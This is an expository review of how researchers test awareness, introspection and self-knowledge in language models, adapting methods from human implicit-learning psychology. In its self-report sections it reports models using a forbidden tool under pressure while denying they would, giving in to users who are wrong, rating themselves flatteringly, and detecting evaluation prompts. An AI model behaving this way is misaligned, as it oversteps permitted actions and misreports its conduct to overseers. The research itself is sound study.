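In a second example, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered 46. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65, but the same change did not affect where the model broke its lines.

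While the model was only writing, the line length guided its behaviour from outside the J-space, which looked like a human dissociation. But the model could report the length as soon as someone asked, so the length's earlier absence from the J-space did not make the knowledge implicit. The experiment also does not show whether the model reported the count it was already keeping or counted again. As with Ma and Xu's questions about grammars, the direct test may have created the knowledge it was meant to detect.

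Dehaene and Naccache describe a further experiment, inspired by Jacoby's process dissociation procedure. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and then had to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, the model could still name France when asked to, but it wrongly named France about five times as often when asked for a different country. The experiment includes both halves of Jacoby's procedure, though the model took the concept from the prompt rather than from earlier learning.

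### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Dehaene and Naccache call the work a landmark. They helped develop the theory that it would support, and they exchanged results with Lindsey while writing, so they are informed critics but not impartial ones. They list several differences between the brain's workspace and the model's. The brain's workspace keeps information active through loops between regions, while a language model makes a single pass through its layers for each token. Human working memory holds three or four items, while the J-space's 25 active words may amount to about six separate ideas, because many of the words are related.

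Another question is whether information enters the workspace all at once or by degrees. In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness triggers either a sudden, widespread response or one that fades. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by giving the model a blend of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for this kind of evidence, though they still consider it unclear whether the J-space has the same limits as the human workspace.

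For awareness tests, Dehaene and Naccache's most useful distinction is between making information available and monitoring it. Subjects who rate an answer as a guess have to assess what they know, which takes more than being able to give the answer. The evidence for monitoring in the J-space is weaker than the evidence for availability. One example is that "damn" appears there after the model fails to suppress a thought it was told to avoid. Dehaene and Naccache want researchers to test whether the J-space also represents the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge.

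### Several partial routes

These findings support part of the assumption behind the human tests. For concepts that a single word can name, the model's reports depend on a small part of its activations, and information elsewhere has little effect on them. The model could therefore have knowledge that lies outside the part its reports depend on. The result also holds in more than one model, at least for unspoken reasoning. On a smaller set of two-step questions, replacing the intermediate word changed the answer as expected in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

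The evidence so far fits several partial routes from knowledge to report, which may share some steps, better than a single system that has access to everything the model knows and produces all its reports. Gemma uses mostly different mechanisms to detect an injected concept and to name it. The J-space could supply the name, but nobody has shown that it also supplies confidence figures or explanations.

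Rules like Reber's remain the least certain case. The standard Jacobian lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a rule such as "X may follow V but not M" does not correspond to one. If the lens showed nothing while a fine-tuned model classified strings, the knowledge might be outside the J-space, or inside it in a form the lens cannot read. When a model classifies well but cannot state the grammar, an examiner can conclude that the knowledge did not reach that report, but would need evidence about routes that nobody has yet mapped to conclude that it could not reach any report.

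## How far does the wording of a question decide what a model reports?

What people report depends heavily on what they were asked to look for. In one experiment, people counted basketball passes in a video while a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game, and about half of them did not report the gorilla. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites studies in which experts did no better. In one, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules did not report a gorilla pasted into it. In another, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

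Some of these people probably saw more than they reported. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments with 25,000 people. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on, and 63.6% of those who had denied noticing anything chose correctly. If the people who didn't know the side guessed at random, about 27% of this group must have known it, since 27% plus half of the remaining 73% is 63.5%.

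In later experiments, some people were shown no extra object but answered the same question. In one, 71% said yes when there was an object and 7% when there was none. People with no preference for either answer would miss an object as often as they wrongly reported one. These people missed it more often (29% against 7%), so their response criterion was cautious. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may say no because they doubt they could identify the object, or because noticing it might look like neglecting the task.

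### Narrow tasks for language models

Shin tested whether a narrow instruction has a similar effect on models. For the text experiment, Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each combining a lung nodule with an emergency such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung. Shin gave every description to four models with each of three instructions: to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, or to report all clinically significant findings. With the last instruction, all four models reported the emergency almost every time.

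In the image experiment, Shin made 48 pictures from 12 chest images by pasting a translucent disc or a yellow star onto the left or right lung. Shin then told the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

| Model | Emergency reported, nodule work-up | Emergency reported, nodule only | Star reported, counting ribs | Star reported, open description |
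|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | 50% | 79% |

The models' rates for the disc ranged from 0% to 70% when they counted ribs and from 67% to 96% when they described the whole image. Both OpenAI models had a rate of 0% when counting.

Shin later audited the images and found two pairs of duplicates, as well as an anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment, which left only eight different radiographs. When the analysis was limited to these eight, every difference was in the same direction as before and the OpenAI models stayed at zero. But Sonnet now reported the disc in 81% of cases while counting and 100% in the open condition, and Haiku in 50% and 81%. Neither difference was statistically significant with so few images, so the evidence from the disc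 is strong only for the OpenAI models.

The text results also need a correction, because the two language models that judged whether each reply mentioned the emergency read only its first 1,500 characters. Three weeks later, Shin repeated the nodule work-up and had the judges read the full replies. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini now reported the emergency about 20% of the time, so they still left it out of most replies. Some of the original omissions may have been mentions that came after the cutoff, but OpenAI may also have changed the models in the meantime.

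The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the hazards were more striking, such as a child entering the road. The models still mentioned the hazard in 58–97% of cases when told to report the status of the vehicle ahead. Larger models did not reliably do better in the medical scenarios. On 24 of these, GPT-5 never mentioned the emergency under either narrow instruction, although many of its replies were empty, leaving only 9 and 21 usable comparisons for the two instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it 83–96% of the time, and in 96% of cases even when the instruction forbade any other finding and counted a mention as a failure.

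### Failing to notice, failing to mention, or obeying

If a user tells a model to mention nothing else and it leaves out the emergency, it has done what the user asked. The zeros in that condition measure obedience, not what the model registered. Shin replies that obedience is no rival explanation, because people also miss the gorilla as a result of an instruction, in their case to count passes. But nobody tells those people not to mention a gorilla, and the experimenter asks them afterwards whether they noticed anything unusual. Their answer makes the omission informative, and Shin's models got no such question.

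Another of Shin's experiments suggests that the models often registered the emergency in the text but did not mention it. Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. With one question, the models' replies averaged 189 characters and almost never included the emergency. With three, the replies averaged 1,046 characters, and Haiku included the emergency 88% of the time. More questions about the nodule should not help a model notice something else, so Haiku had probably also registered the emergency when asked one question but left it out of its short replies. The OpenAI models never included the emergency even with three questions, so reply length cannot be the whole explanation.

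The image results are harder to interpret. Describing the star in one conversation shows that a model can report it, but the model may still have failed to register it in another conversation while counting ribs. A follow-up question would not settle this, because the image would still be in the context and the model could examine it again. An examiner with access to the model's activations during the count could train a probe to detect the star, but the developers of these models do not give outsiders that access.

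The open instruction, which asks for anything artificial, can also prompt false reports. When Shin showed the models images with nothing pasted on them, GPT-4o reported an artificial object 36% of the time. It reported 86% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of 1.38. Haiku reported only 73% of the real objects but made no false reports, and its d′ was 2.32. A question that elicits more reports is therefore not always a more sensitive test. While counting ribs, GPT-4o reported no objects whether or not one was present, so its answers reveal little about its sensitivity. The same is true of o3-mini's answers in Ma and Xu's word-order task, where it rejected nearly every sentence.

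Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues compared a model's answers with its activations in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). They asked Gemma-2-9B to tell prompts typical of testing from prompts typical of real use, and it got 57.5% right, where chance is 50%. When they reworded the questions, its accuracy fell as low as 33.8%. Yet a probe trained on activations from the original questions still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.98. A change in response criterion alone cannot explain a score below chance, because a model that always gave the same answer would get half the questions right.

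This contrast comes from one model, and a simpler kind of probe stayed near chance. The rewording that caused the largest fall also added material relevant to the answer, so phrasing alone may not explain the fall. The probe does not show that the model could use this information, but an examiner who used only the reworded questions would have badly underestimated what the activations contained.

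### Demands unrelated to the knowledge

Shin's narrow and open instructions call for different things, so the reports should differ somewhat. But according to the review of earlier work in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), models' answers are extremely sensitive to small changes in phrasing, even ones that preserve the meaning. The format of a question matters too. In *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, models that got more than 94% of multiple-choice questions right could fall below 25% when they had to complete a text themselves. Guessing can raise a multiple-choice score, but guessing alone could not produce a score of 94%.

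Part of this problem is what developmental psychologists call task demands, the challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a child may fail because they misunderstand the question or cannot hold back a response. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into word problems changes its demands, because a child who can add may still misread the story.

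Hu and Frank tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion weights, none of them trained to follow instructions. In two tasks, they either let the model write its answer or took the answer from the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of options. One of these tasks used trick questions. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, though many people think of $3. In the other two tasks, they compared string probabilities with answers to questions about language, as Hu and Levy had done.

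They called the advantage of the less demanding test the "demand gap". For three of the tasks they measured it in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. A model that gets 80% right with options and 50% without them has a gap of log 4 − log 1, or about 1.4. The gap tended to shrink as models grew, significantly so in the statistical sense for every task except the trick questions. It also shrank during the training of one model with 7 billion weights. A small or lightly trained model that fails to state a rule may therefore have learned the rule but lack the ability to answer the question.

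The less demanding test can also give too much credit. Suppose a model gives $1.50 a probability of 10%, $3 a probability of 5% and some irrelevant answer 40%. It passes the forced choice but is more likely to write the irrelevant answer. Hu and Frank's small models behaved somewhat like this, with a slight preference for the right answer over the intuitive one and a much stronger preference for unusual answers. That slight preference for the right answer is weak evidence that they could solve the problem. Hu and Frank acknowledge that their notion of a demand is informal. Without an independent measure of demand, an examiner could excuse any failure by calling the test too demanding. The large models that Song and colleagues tested also did better when asked about sentences than their string probabilities would suggest, so the test that looks less demanding does not always reveal more.

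Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, point out that researchers usually test machines by direct measures, such as the label a program gives an image. Researchers often use the same measures to compare machines with people, although psychologists have long known that these measures underestimate people. Lepori and Firestone study distorted voice commands that a speech-recognition program can recognize. An earlier team had asked people to transcribe the commands, and called them unintelligible to human listeners when nobody could.

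Lepori and Firestone made new commands by the same method but gave listeners two choices. Listeners picked the real command over the same recording played backwards 71% of the time. They chose the right last word for a familiar phrase 68% of the time and the right answer to a spoken sum 65% of the time. Chance was 50% in each case. Transcription had missed this partial understanding because listeners score on it only when they can identify the words.

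Lepori and Firestone leave open whether machines also need more sensitive tests, but the later results on language models suggest that they do. For example, Sherburn and colleagues scored GPT-3's descriptions of rules only as right or wrong, which hid some partial knowledge, much as transcription hid what the listeners had understood.

### Scoring a set of wordings

An awareness test for a model has to use several wordings, because a single prompt cannot meet Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion if another wording might bring out the knowledge. When one prompt fails to bring it out, it is worth trying another before calling the knowledge implicit. Even a confidence rating depends on the scale the question uses.

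An examiner then has to combine the results from different wordings. Suppose a fine-tuned model classifies strings well, and the examiner asks it which of two letters may follow a given one, using ten wordings with 100 questions each. The model gets 50 right with nine of the wordings and 80 right with the tenth. Its average score of 53% suggests it has almost no reportable knowledge, while its best score of 80% suggests it has a good deal.

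*State of What Art?* (2024) recommends averaging a model's scores over many wordings to measure its robustness, and using each model's score on its best wording to choose a model for a product. The best wording also suits the sensitivity criterion, because answering one fair question correctly is enough to show that a model can report its knowledge. The average shows how often users would get the knowledge by asking in their own words, provided that the tested wordings resemble theirs. It is a poor measure of whether the model can report the knowledge at all, since an examiner could lower it by adding clumsy questions.

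The best score can also mislead, because with enough wordings, one may succeed by luck, and the examiner may be tempted to stop searching as soon as the result suits a theory. Pre-registration limits this freedom by having the examiner publish the wordings and the scoring rule before collecting any answers, as Lepori and Firestone did with the designs and analyses in all five of their experiments. The rule can still use the best wording. For example, the examiner could choose it on half the questions and report its score on the other half.

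A pre-registered set of questions can miss knowledge that a model is able to report if every question makes the same demand. A model that cannot put a grammar into words will fail ten different wordings of "State the rule". The set should also include easier direct tests, such as choosing between two descriptions of the grammar, finding the wrong letter in a string or saying which letters may follow X. If the model fails these as well, the case for implicit knowledge becomes much stronger, although nobody can show that the set is exhaustive.

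The examiner should also ask every question of a copy of the model that has not learned the grammar. This copy is a control, like Shin's images with nothing pasted on them. If it does just as well as the trained model, the wording reveals the answer, and the trained model's success on the question is not evidence that it can report what it learned.

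## What can a self-report show when training has shaped it?

Even well-chosen questions can only elicit what a model has learned to say, and training affects what a model says about itself in at least three ways. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, doubts and motives, so they can produce a convincing account of an inner life whether or not anything in their computation corresponds to it. Developers then train an assistant to describe itself in particular ways, including what it says it will refuse to do and whether it claims to have feelings. Researchers sometimes also fine-tune a model on descriptions of its own behaviour.

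A report can be fluent and correct but unconnected to the state it describes. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI". This may be true, but the model probably got it from its fine-tuning examples or its prompt, not from observing itself. Training can produce denials in the same way. A model trained to say it would never lie will say so whether or not it is true.

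### Explaining oneself from a shared theory

Psychologists found a similar problem in people. In *Telling more than we can know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers had influenced people's behaviour and then asked them to explain it. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and when the experimenters asked whether position had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

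Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour using their culture's shared theories about what usually makes people act. If so, observers who only hear the situation described should guess the causes about as well as the people themselves, and in several studies the observers' guesses closely matched the subjects' reports. When the shared theory happens to be right, the report is right too, even though the person never observed the cause. Nisbett and Wilson's claim was about the processes that lead to a judgement or a choice, and they did not deny that people have private knowledge, for example of what they are attending to.

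When subjects and observers give the same answer, the researcher learns little from the subjects' reports that an observer could not have supplied. The match does not prove that both groups used the same theory, since the subjects could have reached their answer by introspection.

### The same test on language models

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran this kind of comparison on nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They tested three of the models both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 12 entries. They used nine evaluations to measure behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user who is wrong.

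Each evaluation has several conditions. In the one about giving in, a condition is an exam subject, such as law, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another. The model predicts its rate for each subject. The score is the Pearson correlation, r, between the predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the measured rates and 0 if there is no such relation, and a model that makes the same prediction every time also scores 0. Blandfort and Pawar averaged these correlations over all pairings of a model with an evaluation, leaving out those where the behaviour hardly varied or was too noisy to predict:

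| What the model could see | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped predict the model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. Questions about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour at least as well as questions about itself, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better than its own did. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated with the target's behaviour at 0.53.

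Part of the lead of 0.35 over 0.24 may come from averaging, which cancels random errors of individual models. A fairer comparison tests whether a single model's answers fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. When the models had seen the exact questions, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour, only slightly more than the 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Models also made no special use of their own history. Seeing a record of its past rates raised a model's score to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it read the same record as an outside analyst.

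These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing special to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour other models do not share:

1 − (r_pool/c)².

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For example, if r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. The measured share was about 4% for accuracy on exam questions, because the same subjects are hard for different models. It was largest for bias in decisions about people and for two evaluations in which the model acts as an airline's customer-service agent.

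The airline results do not clearly show self-knowledge. When models saw the opening of each task, their answers about themselves correlated with their own behavior at 0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for their answers about AI agents in general. But the other models' answers about themselves predicted that behavior about as well (0.24 and 0.21), and each model's correlation rests on only seven conditions.

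The wording of the questions does not explain the overall result either. In a follow-up on six models, Blandfort and Pawar wrote versions of the questions that differed only in whether they asked about "you" or about a typical AI assistant. When the models were shown the exact test questions, every version scored between 0.32 and 0.38. They also reasoned that if "you" brought out self-knowledge, the difference between a model's two answers should track how its behaviour differs from that of other models, but they found no such relation.

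Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, although the models had to predict their behaviour rather than explain it. People also seem to learn from those around them why people act as they do, which counts against Blandfort and Pawar's view that only a language model could have learned its view of itself from descriptions of others.

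### Denials and flattering answers

Models rated themselves more favorably than they rated AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower on average, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact questions. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher estimates.

A flattering answer can be more accurate than an unflattering one. One evaluation measures how often a model picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. Given only a description of the evaluation, models estimated their own rate 2 points too low on average and the rate for AI agents in general 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, the typical error was about the same for both questions (25 and 27 points). Asking about AI agents in general therefore removes much of the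 understatement but does not make the estimates more accurate.

The most extreme denials came from an evaluation in which a model under pressure can use a forbidden tool. Given only a description, every model flatly denied in every situation that it would use the tool, but the models whose behaviour varied enough to score had used it about 42% of the time on average. When these models were shown the exact scenarios, their answers about AI agents in general correlated with their own behaviour at 0.43, compared with 0.06 for their answers about themselves. One model stopped denying it when the prompt used slang and assured it that models do this all the time, and its answers then correlated with its behaviour at 0.47. The same prompt did not work on the other models.

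A person who says "I wouldn't cheat" may be stating a standard rather than estimating a frequency. Models seem to interpret "would you" in the same way, so an answer of "never" may be neither a lie nor a sign of ignorance. In the follow-up, when models were shown the exact test questions, they often gave exactly zero for themselves and a higher figure for a typical assistant (27% of pairs), but seldom the reverse (3%). Blandfort and Pawar accept that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

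A flat denial of knowledge cannot meet Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion, because the model would give it whether or not it had the knowledge. Correct statements about an artificial grammar are safer evidence. No earlier text describes a grammar that the experimenter has just invented, so a model that states its rules must have learned them from the experiment. But people and assistants often say "I was only guessing", and the model may have learned to say it in training.

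### Models that predicted single answers

Whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies across many situations, Binder and colleagues asked about single answers and found that models had an advantage in predicting themselves. They gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as the second character or whether the answer would be an even number, without writing out its reasoning. They then ran the prompt in a separate conversation to check the prediction.

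Untrained models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on types of prompt it had not practised on. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour:

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
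|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. More training did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old answers more often.

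They suggest that the model simulates itself. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character's name in a story or the length of a response. Llama also had no advantage in predicting itself on a tendency closer to those that Blandfort and Pawar studied. It predicted whether it would give in to a user's hints or doubts with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. The training did not consistently improve the models on other tests of self-knowledge, except for one that closely resembled the training.

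The two studies are easier to reconcile if predicting one's next answer and knowing one's habits are different abilities. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models with Binder's method. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed a similar pattern. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, but have not tested, that the model computes its next answer when it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect this result to the report. On their account, no single computation contains the model's average behaviour over many situations.

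Another of their checks suggests that a model can have an advantage in predicting itself without using knowledge about itself. They showed each model exam questions and asked it to predict how another named model would do. In early tests, its predictions fitted its own results (0.28) better than those of the model it was asked about (0.21). Reading an exam question seems to have led the model to try answering it, and this affected its prediction whichever model it was asked about. But the advantage for self on these questions mostly disappeared in the final tests, so the evidence for this explanation is limited.

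### The dispute over what counts as introspection

Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection in a model. Binder and colleagues require the model to report a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the first model's training data, would not report. They actually gave the second model examples of the first model's behaviour, assuming that these were an adequate substitute for the training data. Under the "lightweight" definition that Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges from the sentence whether its temperature setting is high or low.

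Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like showing someone a thermometer reading taken while they slept. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. For introspection, Song and colleagues require the model's method to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

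They tested the temperature example on four models from OpenAI and Google. The models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at 21 temperatures. Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always judged it to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did when given the same sentence and a description of the request.

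The second experiment does not separate the two definitions as well as it might, because the models' accuracy was no better than chance and their reports would not count as introspection by Comşa and Shanahan's standard either. Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask about, because it affects the choice of each word after the network has computed the probabilities.

The stricter definition also has the odd consequence that Binder and colleagues did not find introspection, although Song and colleagues cite their study as evidence of privileged access. An outsider who wants to know the second character of a model's answer can run the prompt and look, which is more reliable than asking the model to predict it and takes about as much computation. The definition fits better when an outsider would need a probe that takes much more computation than the model's own report.

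For research on implicit learning, the dispute over privileged access matters more for some reports than for others. A subject who correctly states a grammar has reported knowledge of it, even if an observer could state it too. But when a subject says "I know this" or "I was guessing", the examiner needs to know whether the report reflects the subject's own state or only how hard the question looks.

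### Training a model to know what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to improve this second kind of report. They asked a model a factual question in one conversation and, in another, whether it knew the answer. They gave one point for a correct answer and one point for a "yes" or "no" that matched whether the answer was correct. If they had rewarded only the match, a model could have scored perfectly by answering every question wrongly and always saying "no".

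Their training method makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored best. They measured the result with type-2 d′, which compares how often the model outputs "yes" when its answer is right with how often it does so when its answer is wrong. Type-2 d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.04 to 0.92 for Gemma 3 4B. They report that the original Qwen model output "yes" for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, and that these rates rose to 71% and 31% after training. Without this training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.94.

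Training might have given the model access to what it knows, or it might have taught it to say "yes" to questions that look easy. A change in the response criterion (the threshold for saying "yes") is unlikely to explain the result on its own. The original Qwen's probability of saying "yes" separated right from wrong answers with an area of 0.60 under the type-2 curve, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36 under the usual assumptions. Moving the criterion could not have raised d′ to 1.02.

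The best evidence for access comes from invented facts. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on fictional facts, then trained it to say "yes" or "no" to whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions. It became better at judging whether it knew the fictional facts, although this second training had not included them. How easy a question looks should be a poor guide to whether a model has learned an invented fact. The improvement also carried over to other question sets and languages. A further control would check whether the trained model's "yes" and "no" predict another model's right answers equally well. If they did, the training would have taught it to recognise easy questions.

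Even if training did provide access, the trained model's success does not show that the original could have reported the same knowledge, because training may have built a connection between memory and report that did not exist before. Training also raised Qwen's accuracy on the factual questions from 36% to 51%, so the higher d′ partly reflects a change in the answers the model was judging.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models to predict how often they would say "yes" to questions about their behaviour, but the training changed those rates. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions on new topics matched its behaviour before training (a correlation of 0.95) better than its behaviour afterwards (0.85). Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour changed more, but its predictions matched its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74). An examiner therefore has to measure the behaviour again after training to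 judge whether the self-report is right.

### Questionnaires written for people

In all these studies, researchers could compare the model's report with its behavior. Questionnaires taken from human psychology often provide no such check. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes 18 statements from the Metacognition Self-Assessment Scale, which psychologists use with people. The model is told in the prompt that a researcher is studying the self-awareness of language models, and it then rates how often each statement applies to it, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always).

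One statement is "I can deal with the problem voluntarily imposing or inhibiting a behavior on myself." It assumes that the respondent has problems to deal with and remembers how it usually handles them, but a model in a new conversation normally has no record of earlier conversations. Another statement is about being aware that age and life experience can affect other people's thoughts and feelings. A model could agree with it because its training text contains a great deal about people, without monitoring anything in itself.

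Li and colleagues argue that people and models with poor metacognition usually lack access to their internal states, so higher self-ratings are often evidence of better metacognition. But a program that always printed "5" would get the highest ratings. A developer could also raise a model's ratings by training it to sound capable, or lower them by training it to be modest, without changing how well it monitors its answers. Psychologists can check people's ratings on such a scale against other evidence about them, but agreement in people does not show that the scale works for a model that learned to answer from human writing.

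*AwarenessBench* also contains stronger tests. One measures the calibration of a model's confidence on difficult questions, mostly in science and mathematics. In another, the model reports in a separate conversation whether it can answer one of these questions correctly. Training may have shaped these reports just as much, but researchers can at least find out when the reports are wrong.

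## What does unlimited re-testing solve, and what does it leave unsolved?

Researchers can check a model's reports far more often than a person's. People get tired, remember earlier questions and learn from them, so psychologists usually keep awareness tests short. Short tests miss knowledge that people could have reported, and researchers who use them can easily mistake people who only seem unaware for people who are.

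### Short tests and missed knowledge

*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviewed 73 studies of contextual cuing, a task in which people search for a T among L-shaped distractors. Some layouts recur, and people become faster at finding the T in those than in new ones. Afterwards, they try to tell the old layouts from new ones or to guess where a missing T belongs. If they do no better than chance, researchers usually call the learning unconscious.

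Of 181 analyses of these awareness tests, 21.5% found a significant effect, when chance alone should produce about 5%. In the 96 cases where Vadillo and colleagues could calculate the size of the effect, people scored on average 0.31 standard deviations above chance. The typical sample of 16 people would detect an effect of that size only about 21% of the time. Among the nonsignificant results alone, the average effect was still reliably above zero, at 0.16.

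The tests also rarely had more than 40 questions, while the search task usually had over 500 trials. In one experiment, awareness was not significant over 24 trials but became significant over 96. The review shows that most of these null results were weak evidence of unawareness. It does not show that every participant was aware, or that what they could report explains all of their learning. *Is probabilistic cuing of visual search an inflexible attentional habit?* reports that larger studies of a related search task also found awareness where earlier researchers had reported none.

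Suppose that a subject can answer 60% of two-choice questions about a grammar. The table shows how often a test would detect this at the 5% level, counting only scores above chance. The last column does the same for a subject with an accuracy of 53%:

| Independent questions | Right answers needed | Detects 60% accuracy | Detects 53% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 4% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | 14% |
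| 2,000 | 1,038 | almost always | 84% |

A longer test also makes a failure more informative. A score of 10 out of 20 is compatible with any true accuracy from about 28% to 72%, while 1,000 out of 2,000 narrows the range to 48–52%. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict a result, shows the same effect. If the alternative to guessing is that every accuracy between 50% and 100% is equally likely, 10 out of 20 favours guessing by less than 4 to 1, and 1,000 out of 2,000 favours it by about 36 to 1. None of the awareness tests for which Vadillo and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor favoured unawareness by as much as 10 to 1.

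### Selecting subjects who seem unaware

When a group scores above chance on an awareness test, researchers often analyse only the people who scored at or below chance. If these people still show learning, it seems to be unconscious. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) argues that this doesn't follow, because of regression to the mean. A low score on an imperfect test is partly bad luck, and people selected for low scores will usually score closer to the average on any other measure.

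Shanks simulated 200 people whose learning and awareness scores both came from the same knowledge, with separate random errors added. None of them had any unconscious knowledge. The average learning score was 101, and people with awareness scores of zero or less still averaged 64. In the extreme case, if a researcher measured awareness by tossing a coin, the "unaware" half would show as much learning as everyone else.

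Shanks found the same problem in a study by Sklar and colleagues, who hid subtraction problems by showing them to one eye while flashing patterns at the other. On an awareness test, 34 of the 42 participants scored above chance. Sklar and colleagues excluded 25 people who seemed to be aware, and found that the hidden problems still affected how fast the other 17 read out numbers. Shanks calculated that the effect in this group was not reliably larger than regression to the mean alone would predict.

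It is easy to make the same mistake with a model. Suppose a model has learned 100 rules and answers 60% of two-choice questions about each one correctly. An examiner asks 20 questions per rule and calls a rule unreported if the model gets 10 or fewer right. About 24 of the rules will qualify by chance, and if the model applies them well, they will look like implicit knowledge. When the examiner asks new questions about those 24 rules, the model will get about 60% right.

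Shanks recommends this kind of second measurement, with one awareness test to select the subjects and an independent one to estimate what they know. This is easy to do with a model, but the second test needs new questions, because a model that misread a question the first time will probably misread it again.

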